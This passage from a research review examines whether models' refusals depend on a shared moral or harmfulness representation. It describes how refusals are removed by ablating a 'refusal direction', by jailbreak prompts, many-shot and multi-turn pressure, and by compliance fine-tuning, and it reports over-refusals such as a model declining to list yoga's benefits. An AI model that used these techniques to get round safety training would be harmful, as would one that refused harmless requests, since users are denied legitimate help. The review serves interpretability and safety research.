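The cosine between b and m is only 0.2. But moral differences contribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of spread along b, about as much as the 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 units from grammar. The correlation between the projections on m and b is then

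2 / √(2² + 1.96²) ≈ 0.71

If moral differences dominate the activations, a small overlap can therefore badly distort a weak judgment. It would barely affect the moral judgment, because a 2-unit difference in grammar is small compared with a 10-unit difference in morality. This could explain the asymmetry in the ratings.

The price results fit a single axis of goodness less well. In Qwen2.5 7B, projections on the moral and price directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and at −0.80 in a middle one. The correlation also changed sign in Gemma and Mistral models. In those middle layers, good deeds lay towards the cheap end of the price direction.

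Some of the entanglement is already present in base models, before later training. Cho and colleagues compared only activations, because base models are poor at rating tasks, and found significant correlations both in base models and in versions trained to follow instructions. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations did not differ significantly between the two versions. In Mistral Small, however, they differed by more than 1 at some layers, so one must have been positive and the other negative. Later training can therefore change the relation considerably.

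### Why the ablation had to be doubled

If moral information interferes with judgments of grammar and price, removing it should improve them. Ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not change even the models' moral ratings reliably, so Cho and colleagues subtracted the projection twice:

x′ = x − 2(x · d)d

This reverses the moral component. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), it gives (−3, 4) instead of (0, 4).

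In Qwen2.5 7B, the doubled ablation lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. The moral direction therefore affects the model's judgments of grammar and price.

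Cho and colleagues aren't sure why they had to double the ablation, but suggest that the model may store moral information redundantly. Suppose a good deed raises the price rating by 2 points, 1 through the direction d and 1 through other parts of the activation. Ordinary ablation leaves a distortion of 1 point. Doubling the ablation reverses d, so its contribution becomes −1 and cancels the other point. If the whole distortion had passed through d, ordinary ablation would have removed it, and doubling would have turned +2 into −2. The improvement from doubling therefore supports their explanation and suggests that d carries only part of the moral information that affects prices.

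### The same attention heads for theft, rudeness and a badly cut hedge

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) use comparisons that are closer to morality than grammar and price are. They point out that a component that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to the moral content, the request to judge conduct by some standard, or the word "morally".

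They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, one version better than the other. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed:

| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
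| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming the hedges of a mansion | Hacking the hedges of a mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

Liga and colleagues added either "is morally" or just "is" to the end of each phrase and gave the result to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They scored each model's prediction of the next word by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "good" and "justified", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones.

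They then looked for the attention heads responsible for the verdict. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the score changed. They divided this change by the total for all heads to get the head's share of the effect.

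In each model, Liga and colleagues selected ten heads using an older set of moral pairs, then measured the heads' combined share on the new pairs. If the heads were specific to morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads therefore matter about equally for all five standards, even though they were chosen for their effect on moral verdicts.

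The models also depend on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average reduced the score difference between the two versions of a moral pair by a median of 23%, and by 28% for the other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced the difference by 1 to 3%.

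The heads also help evaluate things other than conduct. Liga and colleagues added phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these phrases as on the pairs about norms. Their share was somewhat smaller for phrases about things, such as the harvest, but still about four times that of ten random heads. This suggests that the heads form a circuit for evaluation in general, which contributes somewhat more when the phrase concerns people.

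### One direction that moves every verdict

The same study contains the most direct test of a general evaluative direction. Liga and colleagues averaged the difference in activation between the better and worse versions of non-moral norm pairs, about tents, hedges and table manners, then added it to the activations for other phrases. In all 14 models, adding this direction made verdicts on moral conduct more favourable. It did the same for verdicts on norms and descriptive phrases. The shift was 40 to 240% of the original difference between the two versions of a pair. A direction computed from moral pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the one computed from non-moral pairs.

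These cosines are high partly because Liga and colleagues took the activations at the last token, when the model is about to write a word such as "good" or "wrong". The direction could therefore represent an upcoming word of praise or criticism, which every kind of verdict requires, rather than an evaluation that the model also uses elsewhere.

One experiment supports this concern. The models had to choose between two phrases labelled A and B, so the answer contained no evaluative word. In this test, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of ten, but only in about half of the models. Liga and colleagues also gave the models plain text without the chat format, so the results don't show how a chatbot evaluates a user's request.

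### What remains specific to morality

The models do represent which standard applies. Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, and in 81 to 92% of cases the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen. Guessing among the five standards would give 20%. The models also distinguished phrases that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. In 84% of these pairs, they gave more probability to moral words when the risk fell on someone else.

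This information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this reduced the score difference between the better and worse moral phrases by 2 to 11% and affected the other verdicts less or not at all.

Many apparently moral features turned out to detect the word "morally". Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished prompts ending in "is morally" from neutral ones. The features responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" 70 to 99% as strongly as to moral phrases. Without the word "morally", their response to moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" hardly activated them either.

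This cue-word problem affects any study that finds its moral components by comparing prompts that contain a moral word with prompts that don't. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models may still have features for moral content. With better controls, Liga and colleagues found some features specific to moral pairs, and removing them weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 10% in some small models.

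### Why the probes found such low cosines

Reblitz-Richardson's mean cosine of 0.013 between non-moral concepts does not rule out a general evaluative direction. That average includes no comparison between a moral and a non-moral direction, and only two of the six concepts, sentiment and grammaticality, have an obvious good and bad side. Those two form one of 15 pairs, so the average would also be 0.013 if their cosine were 0.2 and every other pair's were 0.

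The studies also use different contrasts, and Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all tokens, whereas the others used the last one.

| Study | Contrast | Activation used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral text against neutral text | Average over all tokens | Mean cosine of 0.26 between foundations |
| Yu and colleagues | Moral wrongs against breaches of convention | Last token | Several separable foundations |
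| Cho and colleagues | Good against bad, for each kind of value | Last token | Moral and grammar projections correlate at up to 0.75 |
| Liga and colleagues | Better against worse version of a phrase | Last token, just before a verdict | Cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 between moral and other norms |

A general sense of good and bad can cancel out of Reblitz-Richardson's contrast, just as moral valence can. It also mostly cancels out when Yu and colleagues subtract breaches of convention from moral wrongs, because both are bad. So one study can find separate foundations and another a shared evaluative direction without contradiction.

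### What a general evaluative direction would imply

If the shared direction is evaluative in general, the moral domains do share a representation, as the hypothesis claims, but that representation covers more than morality. By the earlier arithmetic, a push of 4 units along the direction for non-moral norms would move moral verdicts by 2.9 to 3.8 units at cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. Making a model favour bad manners or careless reasoning could then weaken its judgment that fraud is wrong, even without any argument about morality.

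Cho and colleagues propose a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour changes or reverses an entangled sense of value, and the change spreads because the kinds of value were already close together. They have not yet tested this. Fine-tuning on ugly or vulgar but harmless text would help test it, because if the shared direction is purely moral, there is no reason to expect such training to cause misalignment.

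A general "good versus bad" direction can't explain refusals on its own, because chatbots will write clumsy verse or ungrammatical sentences on request but refuse to help with fraud. If refusal depends on this direction at all, the model must combine it with other information, such as which standard applies or whether anyone would be harmed.

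## What the decision to refuse reads

According to the hypothesis, a chatbot refuses to write a scam letter because it represents the request as bad. Moral directions could overlap even if this were false, so researchers have looked for the information the decision to refuse depends on.

### One direction behind most refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation for 128 harmless instructions from the mean for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, and each subtraction gave one candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best removed refusals of harmful requests when ablated and caused refusals of harmless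 ones when added.

Ablating this direction at every layer and token largely removed the models' ability to refuse. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation hardly changed other abilities, and the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original results on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic.

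The harmful instructions covered many kinds of harm, and a single direction was enough to remove refusals across all of them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the direction means and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". Their comparison of harmful and harmless requests can't show whether it represents harm or refusal, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused.

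Later work found that a single direction sometimes accounts for only part of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several directions that each affect refusal, and ablating one barely changes how the model represents another. Directions found later in the search were less effective, so there may be only a few. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one direction lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. In GPT-OSS, no single direction removed more than 4% of refusals without making the answers incoherent.

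### A shared exit or a shared concept

Two designs would produce the result that Arditi and colleagues found. In one, the model has separate detectors for fraud, weapons, sexual content and so on, and each can activate the same refusal direction. In the other, the model has a single representation of how morally bad a request is, and that representation activates the refusal direction.

Let r be the projection on the refusal direction, and suppose that the model refuses when r is above some threshold. With separate detectors d₁, d₂ and so on, each with its own weight,

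r = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + ...

With a single moral concept m,

r = wm

Ablating the refusal direction sets r to zero in both designs, so all refusals disappear and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The designs respond differently to changes earlier in the calculation. Lowering the insult detector's output leaves refusals about fraud intact, whereas lowering m weakens refusals about both insults and fraud.

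Copyright, like an arbitrary forbidden word, is a useful test case because a model may refuse to reproduce song lyrics without judging the request to be immoral. To show that refusal depends on a moral concept, researchers have to change the model's representation of that concept and measure whether refusal changes.

### Harmfulness without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, which researchers had often used to measure harmfulness as well. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. A model can therefore judge a request harmless and still refuse it, which may explain some refusals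 of innocent questions.

*HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable, and reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts its answer. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. The cosine rose to 0.977 when Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the instruction. The two directions came from overlapping sets of examples, so the high value is weak evidence that the model treats harmfulness and refusal as one thing.

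Some evidence suggests that models use the harmfulness direction. Adding it to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B reversed 33% of the model's judgments. But a similar effect in Llama 3.1 disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with a random direction for comparison.

The harmfulness direction is closer to moral valence than the refusal direction is, but Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 85% of it still lies outside the moral directions in GPT-OSS and two other reasoning models. The overlap is larger in OLMo-3. A model could refuse a request because it detects danger, while making little use of the representation it uses to judge theft or betrayal in a story.

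### The same exit in other languages

Refusal directions computed from different languages can be interchangeable. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed them from English and three other languages in which the models reliably refuse harmful requests. Ivanova (2026) reports in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that the three were German, Chinese and Thai, and that ablating the direction computed from any of them raised compliance to about 90% or more in every language tested. The 2025 paper attributed this to the directions being nearly parallel.

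Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction removed refusals in English almost as well as the English direction did, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on them.

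Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism therefore seems to work at least partly in both languages, but harmful requests rarely trigger it. Harmful and harmless requests were also much harder to tell apart by their activations in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, which supports the view that a refusal mechanism can work across languages even when the detection of harmful requests does not.

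### Refusal and moral judgment in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson ran the most detailed test of whether refusal depends on moral representation, in a study that tracked OLMo-3's moral subspace through training. The refusal direction's projection onto that subspace has only 0.10 of the direction's length, or 1% of its squared length. For comparison, when Reblitz-Richardson projected one of the three moral directions onto the other two, the projection had between 0.52 and 0.64 of its length.

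The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson computed the moral directions from the words of the text and the refusal direction from the decision token, which is the formatting token just before the model's answer.

At the decision token, activations vary along only about 15 dimensions, and even the moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson recomputed there scored no higher than random directions. A low projection at that token therefore can't show that moral information is absent.

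Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared two directions from the same token. One separates refusing from complying, and the other separates approving from disapproving moral judgments:

| Model | Cosine between refusal and moral judgment | 95% of random directions score below |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The random values are high because there are so few dimensions. None of the three cosines is large enough to show a link between refusal and moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo-3 and Llama as active separation, but cosines between unrelated directions can easily be this low. In a space with 15 equally important dimensions, nearly three in ten random pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Qwen's result is the least certain because it depends on how the activations are rescaled.

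The refusal direction also comes largely from later training. Its cosine with the closest equivalent in the base model is 0.155, compared with 0.07 for the top 5% of random directions. Refusal could still have a moral basis, because the new direction could take its input from a moral representation already in the base model.

### The interchange test

To find out what information refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help embezzling from an employer and the other is for help managing the employer's money honestly. The test has four steps:

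1. Run the model on both requests and record their activations, a and b.
2. Run the first request again, but replace the information that reaches the decision token with information from the second. Measure how far this moves the activation there along the refusal direction. This is the full effect.
3. Repeat the replacement using only the part of the difference that lies in the moral subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, a becomes a + P(b − a) instead of b.
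4. Divide the restricted effect by the full effect. A result near 1 means that the moral subspace can account for the whole effect on refusal, and a result near 0 means that it accounts for almost none of it.

The results for the first 23 pairs were:

| Information replaced | Movement along the refusal direction | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −0.083 | 100% |
| Moral subspace only | −0.028 | 34% |
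| Harmfulness direction only | −0.026 | 31% |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.064 | 76% |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | 1% |

The moral subspace has a far larger effect than random directions, but most of the effect comes from outside it. The harmfulness direction alone has almost as much effect as the whole subspace. The shares from inside and outside the subspace add up to 110%, which is within the margin of error of 100%.

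Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 pairs, for a total of 42, and widened the moral subspace from 1 direction to 16. The same procedure applied to moral judgment shows whether the added directions contain moral information that the model uses:

| Directions in the subspace | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
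| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Widening the moral subspace keeps increasing its effect on moral judgment, but its share of the effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter.

The sample is too small to be sure of the contrast between refusal and judgment. The 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 13% to 41%. In a direct comparison using the original three-direction subspace, the share for judgment was 21 points higher than for refusal, but the interval ran from −7 to 39 points. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The contrast also depends on the layer. Four layers earlier, the gap was much smaller, with shares of 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment.

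Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm. But the harmfulness direction accounts for only about a third of the effect in the full sample, so most of what drives refusal remains unidentified. The attention heads' contribution to refusal is spread widely. It takes 67 heads to account for 80% of it, and none of the ten most important responds clearly to moral content or harm. This pattern would fit separate reasons for refusal feeding into one shared direction, but a moral concept spread over many heads could look similar.

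The moral subspace also comes from contrasts between moral and neutral text, so it measures moral salience. Some information about good and bad could lie outside it and still affect refusal. The 66% share for judgment weakens this objection, because it shows the subspace contains much of what the model uses to approve or disapprove.

### Removing one and measuring the other

Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero on a set of borderline and harmful requests. Its accuracy on 48 moral judgments fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one question. The model can therefore stop refusing without losing its ability to judge right and wrong.

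Testing the hypothesis requires doing the opposite, removing moral judgment to see whether refusals disappear. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the judgment direction at one layer, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. No request changed from refusal to compliance, and ablating random directions had no effect. Moral judgment and refusal are therefore not completely independent in OLMo-3, but the hypothesis predicts that refusals should fall.

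This result deserves little weight. Ablating the refusal direction at the same layer also increased refusals, to 78, even though removing that direction from the weights eliminates them. The single-layer method evidently does something other than switch off a direction's function. OLMo-3 is also poorly suited to studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a set graded by severity. The interchange test measured movement along its refusal direction, not actual refusals.

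### Llama is different

Llama 3.1 refuses much more consistently, and its refusals depend much more on moral content. Reblitz-Richardson ran the interchange test on it and on Qwen2.5:

| Model | Share for refusal | Share for moral judgment | Harmfulness direction alone, for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 24% | 66% | 33% |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 43% | 53% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 | 54% | about 66% | 38% |
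| Llama 3.1, layer 12 | 85% | 79% | 59% |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounts for most of the effect on refusal, more than the harmfulness direction does. Qwen's result falls in between, but it is inconclusive because it comes from only 19 pairs.

Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its accuracy on moral judgment from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. At half strength, the intervention lowered accuracy by 8 points without changing the refusal rate. This is the study's best evidence that refusal and moral judgment can share a representation.

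The Llama results also show that cosines at the decision token are a poor guide to whether two decisions depend on the same information. Llama had the lowest cosine of the three models, 0.08, but the strongest causal link between moral content and refusal.

GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, and what refusal depends on in such a model may vary with the argument it has just written. When Reblitz-Richardson changed that argument, the model refused all 7 harmless requests and complied with 6 out of 10 harmful ones. Its refusal direction is more similar to harmfulness (0.49) than to the rest of the moral subspace (0.13), but Reblitz-Richardson has not run the interchange test on this model.

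Refusal therefore appears to depend broadly on moral representation in Llama, but only to a limited extent in OLMo-3. The models differ in training data, size and safety training, so the study can't show which of these causes the difference.

### Kinds of refusal as subspaces

If different kinds of refusal share a final mechanism, comparing them should also reveal it. For *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues wrote 100 requests in each of five categories: harm, copyright, sexual content, deception or malice, and platform policy violations. They gave each request to a model twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other. For each category, they then found the two directions along which these differences varied most, which together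 define a plane.

To compare two planes, they measured overlap. Let θ₁ be the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other, and let θ₂ be the smallest angle between the directions that remain at right angles to that first pair. Then

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Overlap ranges from 0 for planes completely at right angles to 1 for identical planes. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. Random planes in these models have an overlap of about 0.0005.

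Sharma and colleagues suspected that the categories might look alike only because they all involve the same choice between refusing and complying. They removed the two directions most closely related to that choice across all the categories, then measured the overlap again. They report that overlap starts high and becomes more varied, but in their averages over the last 12 layers, it fell only in Llama 3, from 0.83 to 0.67. In Gemma 2 and Mistral, it started lower and rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27 and from 0.30 to 0.33.

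The remaining overlap varies widely from one pair of categories to another. In one layer of Gemma 2, it was 0.69 between deceptive and sexual requests but only 0.06 between harmful and sexual ones. The categories therefore share more than the choice to refuse, though not a single uniform representation.

### Why one category affects the others

Sharma and colleagues next removed each category's plane and measured the effect on refusals in all five. Their measure was the log-probability of the word "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". A fall of 6.71 divides the odds of refusing by about 800. The results for the same layer of Gemma 2 were:

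| Plane removed | Harmful | Against policy | Deceptive | Sexual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.17 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.73 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.86 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.25 |
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.70 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.44 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.84 |

Removing the "against policy" plane lowers the score for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the "harmful" plane lowers the score for policy violations by only 0.21. Removing a random plane has an effect 147 to 319 times smaller than removing a real one, depending on the model.

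Within each row, however, the numbers are almost the same, so the effect depends on which plane is removed and hardly at all on the kind of request. A shared exit would produce this pattern. If the planes contained separate detectors, removing one would mainly affect its own category. If they contained one moral concept, removing a plane should affect copyright requests less than requests involving violence or deception, but in Gemma it affects them about as much.

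Llama 3 again differs somewhat. Whichever plane Sharma and colleagues removed, copyright refusals weakened least and refusals of harmful requests weakened most. This could mean that moral content plays a larger part in Llama's refusals, as the interchange test suggests. It could also mean that Llama initially refused harmful requests with higher certainty, which left more room for those refusals to weaken.

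Overlap does not predict the size of the effects well, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama 3, 0.21 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma 2. Sharma and colleagues propose that a plane has wider effects if it lies closer to the directions for the final choice. Two planes in this layer of Gemma do not fit that explanation well. The copyright plane lies closest to those directions but makes the model refuse more, and the deceptive plane is nearly at right angles to them but has one of the largest effects.

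The experiment can show only a limited amount about morality, for two reasons. The models had to begin every answer with "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", so anything that affects the choice between those words will affect all five categories. Sharma and colleagues also found the same kind of spread in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements. Removing the plane for matters of opinion changed how readily the models agreed about geography, history and mathematics. Those subjects share no moral concept, so spread between categories isn't by itself evidence of a shared moral concept.

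### Directions for seven kinds of harm

In an informal report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace compared kinds of harm more directly. They computed a separate harmfulness direction in OLMo-3 for each of seven categories, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violations, and tracked each direction across 39 checkpoints.

The directions for different kinds of harm had a common component but never merged into one. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons were fairly close together. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was furthest. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the others during later training, so training a model for conversation may make its representation of harm slightly more uniform.

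The common component may be partly an artefact. Maruyama and Pace contrasted all seven categories with the same harmless prompts, and in Reblitz-Richardson's control experiment that design gave unrelated concepts a mean cosine of 0.53. Some of the grouping was also present before the model had learned anything, so it must come partly from the wording of the prompts.

When Maruyama and Pace added harmfulness directions from later checkpoints to the finished chatbot's activations, its refusal rate rose from 32% to nearly 100% in some cases. Subtracting the directions lowered the rate only modestly. They infer that harmfulness is one of several causes of refusal. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a rate of 32% has less room to fall than to rise. But if harmfulness were the only cause, subtracting enough of it should have removed most refusals.

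## How far lost refusals spread across kinds of harm

The third claim of the hypothesis is that giving in to requests for insults makes a chatbot less likely to refuse to help with fraud. Researchers have broken refusals with both prompts and fine-tuning, and the loss often spreads widely across kinds of harm, especially after fine-tuning. It is harder to show that morality has anything to do with the spread.

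### From one jailbreak to another

Some jailbreak prompts present the request as fiction, and others add strings of characters that make no sense to a reader. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether these methods change a model's activations in the same way. For each type of jailbreak, they ran 282 harmful requests with and without the jailbreak and recorded the activation at the last token of the instruction. They used the difference between the mean activations with and without the jailbreak as that type's jailbreak vector.

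In four chat models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had mean cosines of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed jailbreaks of the same and other types. They used only jailbreaks that had worked before, so the success rate without any intervention was 100%. These are the average rates that remained:

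| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of the jailbreaks, while disturbing the activations at random stopped about a third. In the first three models, much of the effect disappeared when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors, which suggests that these jailbreaks work partly by making the model represent a request as less harmful. The effect hardly changed in MPT, so harmfulness can't be the whole explanation. The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness reading most also weren't the most successful.

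Subtracting a vector that points away from "harmful" pushes the activations towards "harmful", which can cause a refusal by itself. Subtracting it can therefore stop a jailbreak without undoing the particular change the jailbreak made.

The larger problem for the hypothesis is that each vector is an average over many kinds of harmful request. The experiment shows that jailbreak methods have something in common, but it doesn't test whether fraud and cruelty do. That would require deriving vectors from one kind of harm and testing them on another.

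*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes such a test in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The researchers computed a direction from jailbreaks in one of five harm categories and used it as a defence in the other four. With the self-harm direction, jailbreaks still succeeded 3.8% of the time for harm to animals, about 13% for privacy violations and for violence, and 24.6% for financial harm. The defence works across categories, but a single refusal mechanism for all of them would produce the same result.

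### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Few experiments test whether a model's compliance on one topic changes its refusals on another in the same conversation. In the closest, an early one, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that examples of compliance from a single other harm category did not weaken Claude 2.0's refusals about deception, but examples from many other categories did.

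The failure of the single category to weaken other refusals is evidence against a strongly shared moral direction, at least in that model. A partly shared direction could explain both results, because varied examples would push the model more along the common direction, and that push affects other domains more than a push along one domain's own direction. But varied examples also show the model an assistant that answers everything, which it could imitate without any notion of good and bad.

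In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cybersecurity requests that could serve either defence or attack. Before each request, the conversation showed the assistant refusing or granting an earlier one. The models complied 42% of the time after a refusal, 68% after help with an unrelated password reset, and 77% after help with the same request.

This pattern may mostly be refusal spreading from one topic to another, rather than compliance. That part of the study has no figure for requests made without earlier conversation. In a larger set of 400 cases, the models complied with 75% of requests made directly, 58% after a refusal and 81% after an acceptance. The earlier refusal made more difference than the earlier acceptance, and the small gain from acceptance did not appear when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set. Also, agreeing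 to a password reset is not a moral concession.

The effect of an earlier refusal varies between developers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for contested opinions about types of institution. Immediately after a refusal on an unrelated topic, compliance rose by 17 points in Claude Opus 5 and 11 points in Opus 4.5, but fell by 12 to 30 points in five other models. After the models answered a harmless factual question, compliance fell in all nine, by about 18 points on average, so answering one request doesn't generally make a model more willing to answer the next. None of these requests was harmful, and the results may not apply to refusals of requests involving fraud or violence.

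In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that at first refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply as a simulated user kept pressing. Safety started to fall around the third or fourth turn. The suggested reason is that earlier concessions remain in the conversation and make further ones more likely. This could happen within a single topic, so it doesn't show that a model that gives in to requests for insults becomes less likely to refuse requests for help with fraud.

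### Training on one kind of harm

The spread is much clearer after compliance fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer harmful requests. In 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single mild prompt made a model more compliant in every category of SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that chatbots should refuse.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each to comply with requests from one of six categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, or violence and extremism. Each copy learned from the same small number of examples. Another model then rated the copies' answers in 16 categories on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

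The average was about 4.6, and answers in a copy's own training category scored only slightly higher than the rest. The main exception was the copy trained on privacy. Maruyama and Pace had found that the harmfulness direction for privacy was the furthest from the others in OLMo-3, so a partly shared representation of harm might explain the exception. But Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it could also be an accident of one run.

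An average of 4.6 out of 5 also leaves little room for differences between categories. If training continues far past the point where a model stops refusing, weakly and strongly related categories will both score near the maximum. Less training might have shown that some categories were more closely connected than others.

Kabir and Tiganj also tested how models trained on a mixture of harms judged requests. The models complied with harmful requests but still rated them as serious policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Telling the models to reflect on safety before answering reduced the harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 5.0 to 1.0 and of Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. The hypothesis explains the spread by saying that a push weakens the judgment that a request is bad. These results are evidence against that explanation, because the models still had the judgment but had stopped acting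 on it.

Qwen kept more of its general moral judgment after training than Llama did. On the common-sense part of the ETHICS benchmark, Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 72%, while Llama's fell from 71% to 62%. Llama's accuracy on the part about virtues also fell, from 87% to 70%. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that refusal and moral judgment are more closely linked in Llama. But Llama also did worse on tests of truthfulness and social bias, so the training may have damaged it more generally.

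### When general data does more damage than data from the same domain

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen coding model on three equal-sized sets of harmful data, two about code and cyberattacks and one about harm in general. All three sets made the model less likely to refuse requests for malicious code, and the general set had the largest effect. After training on it, the model complied with 92 to 98% of requests on three benchmarks of harmful code.

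A shared notion of bad can explain why general data weakens refusals of malicious code, but not why it weakens them more than code data does. According to the earlier arithmetic, a push along the direction for malicious code should weaken those refusals more than an equal push along a direction common to all harms, unless the domains are identical.

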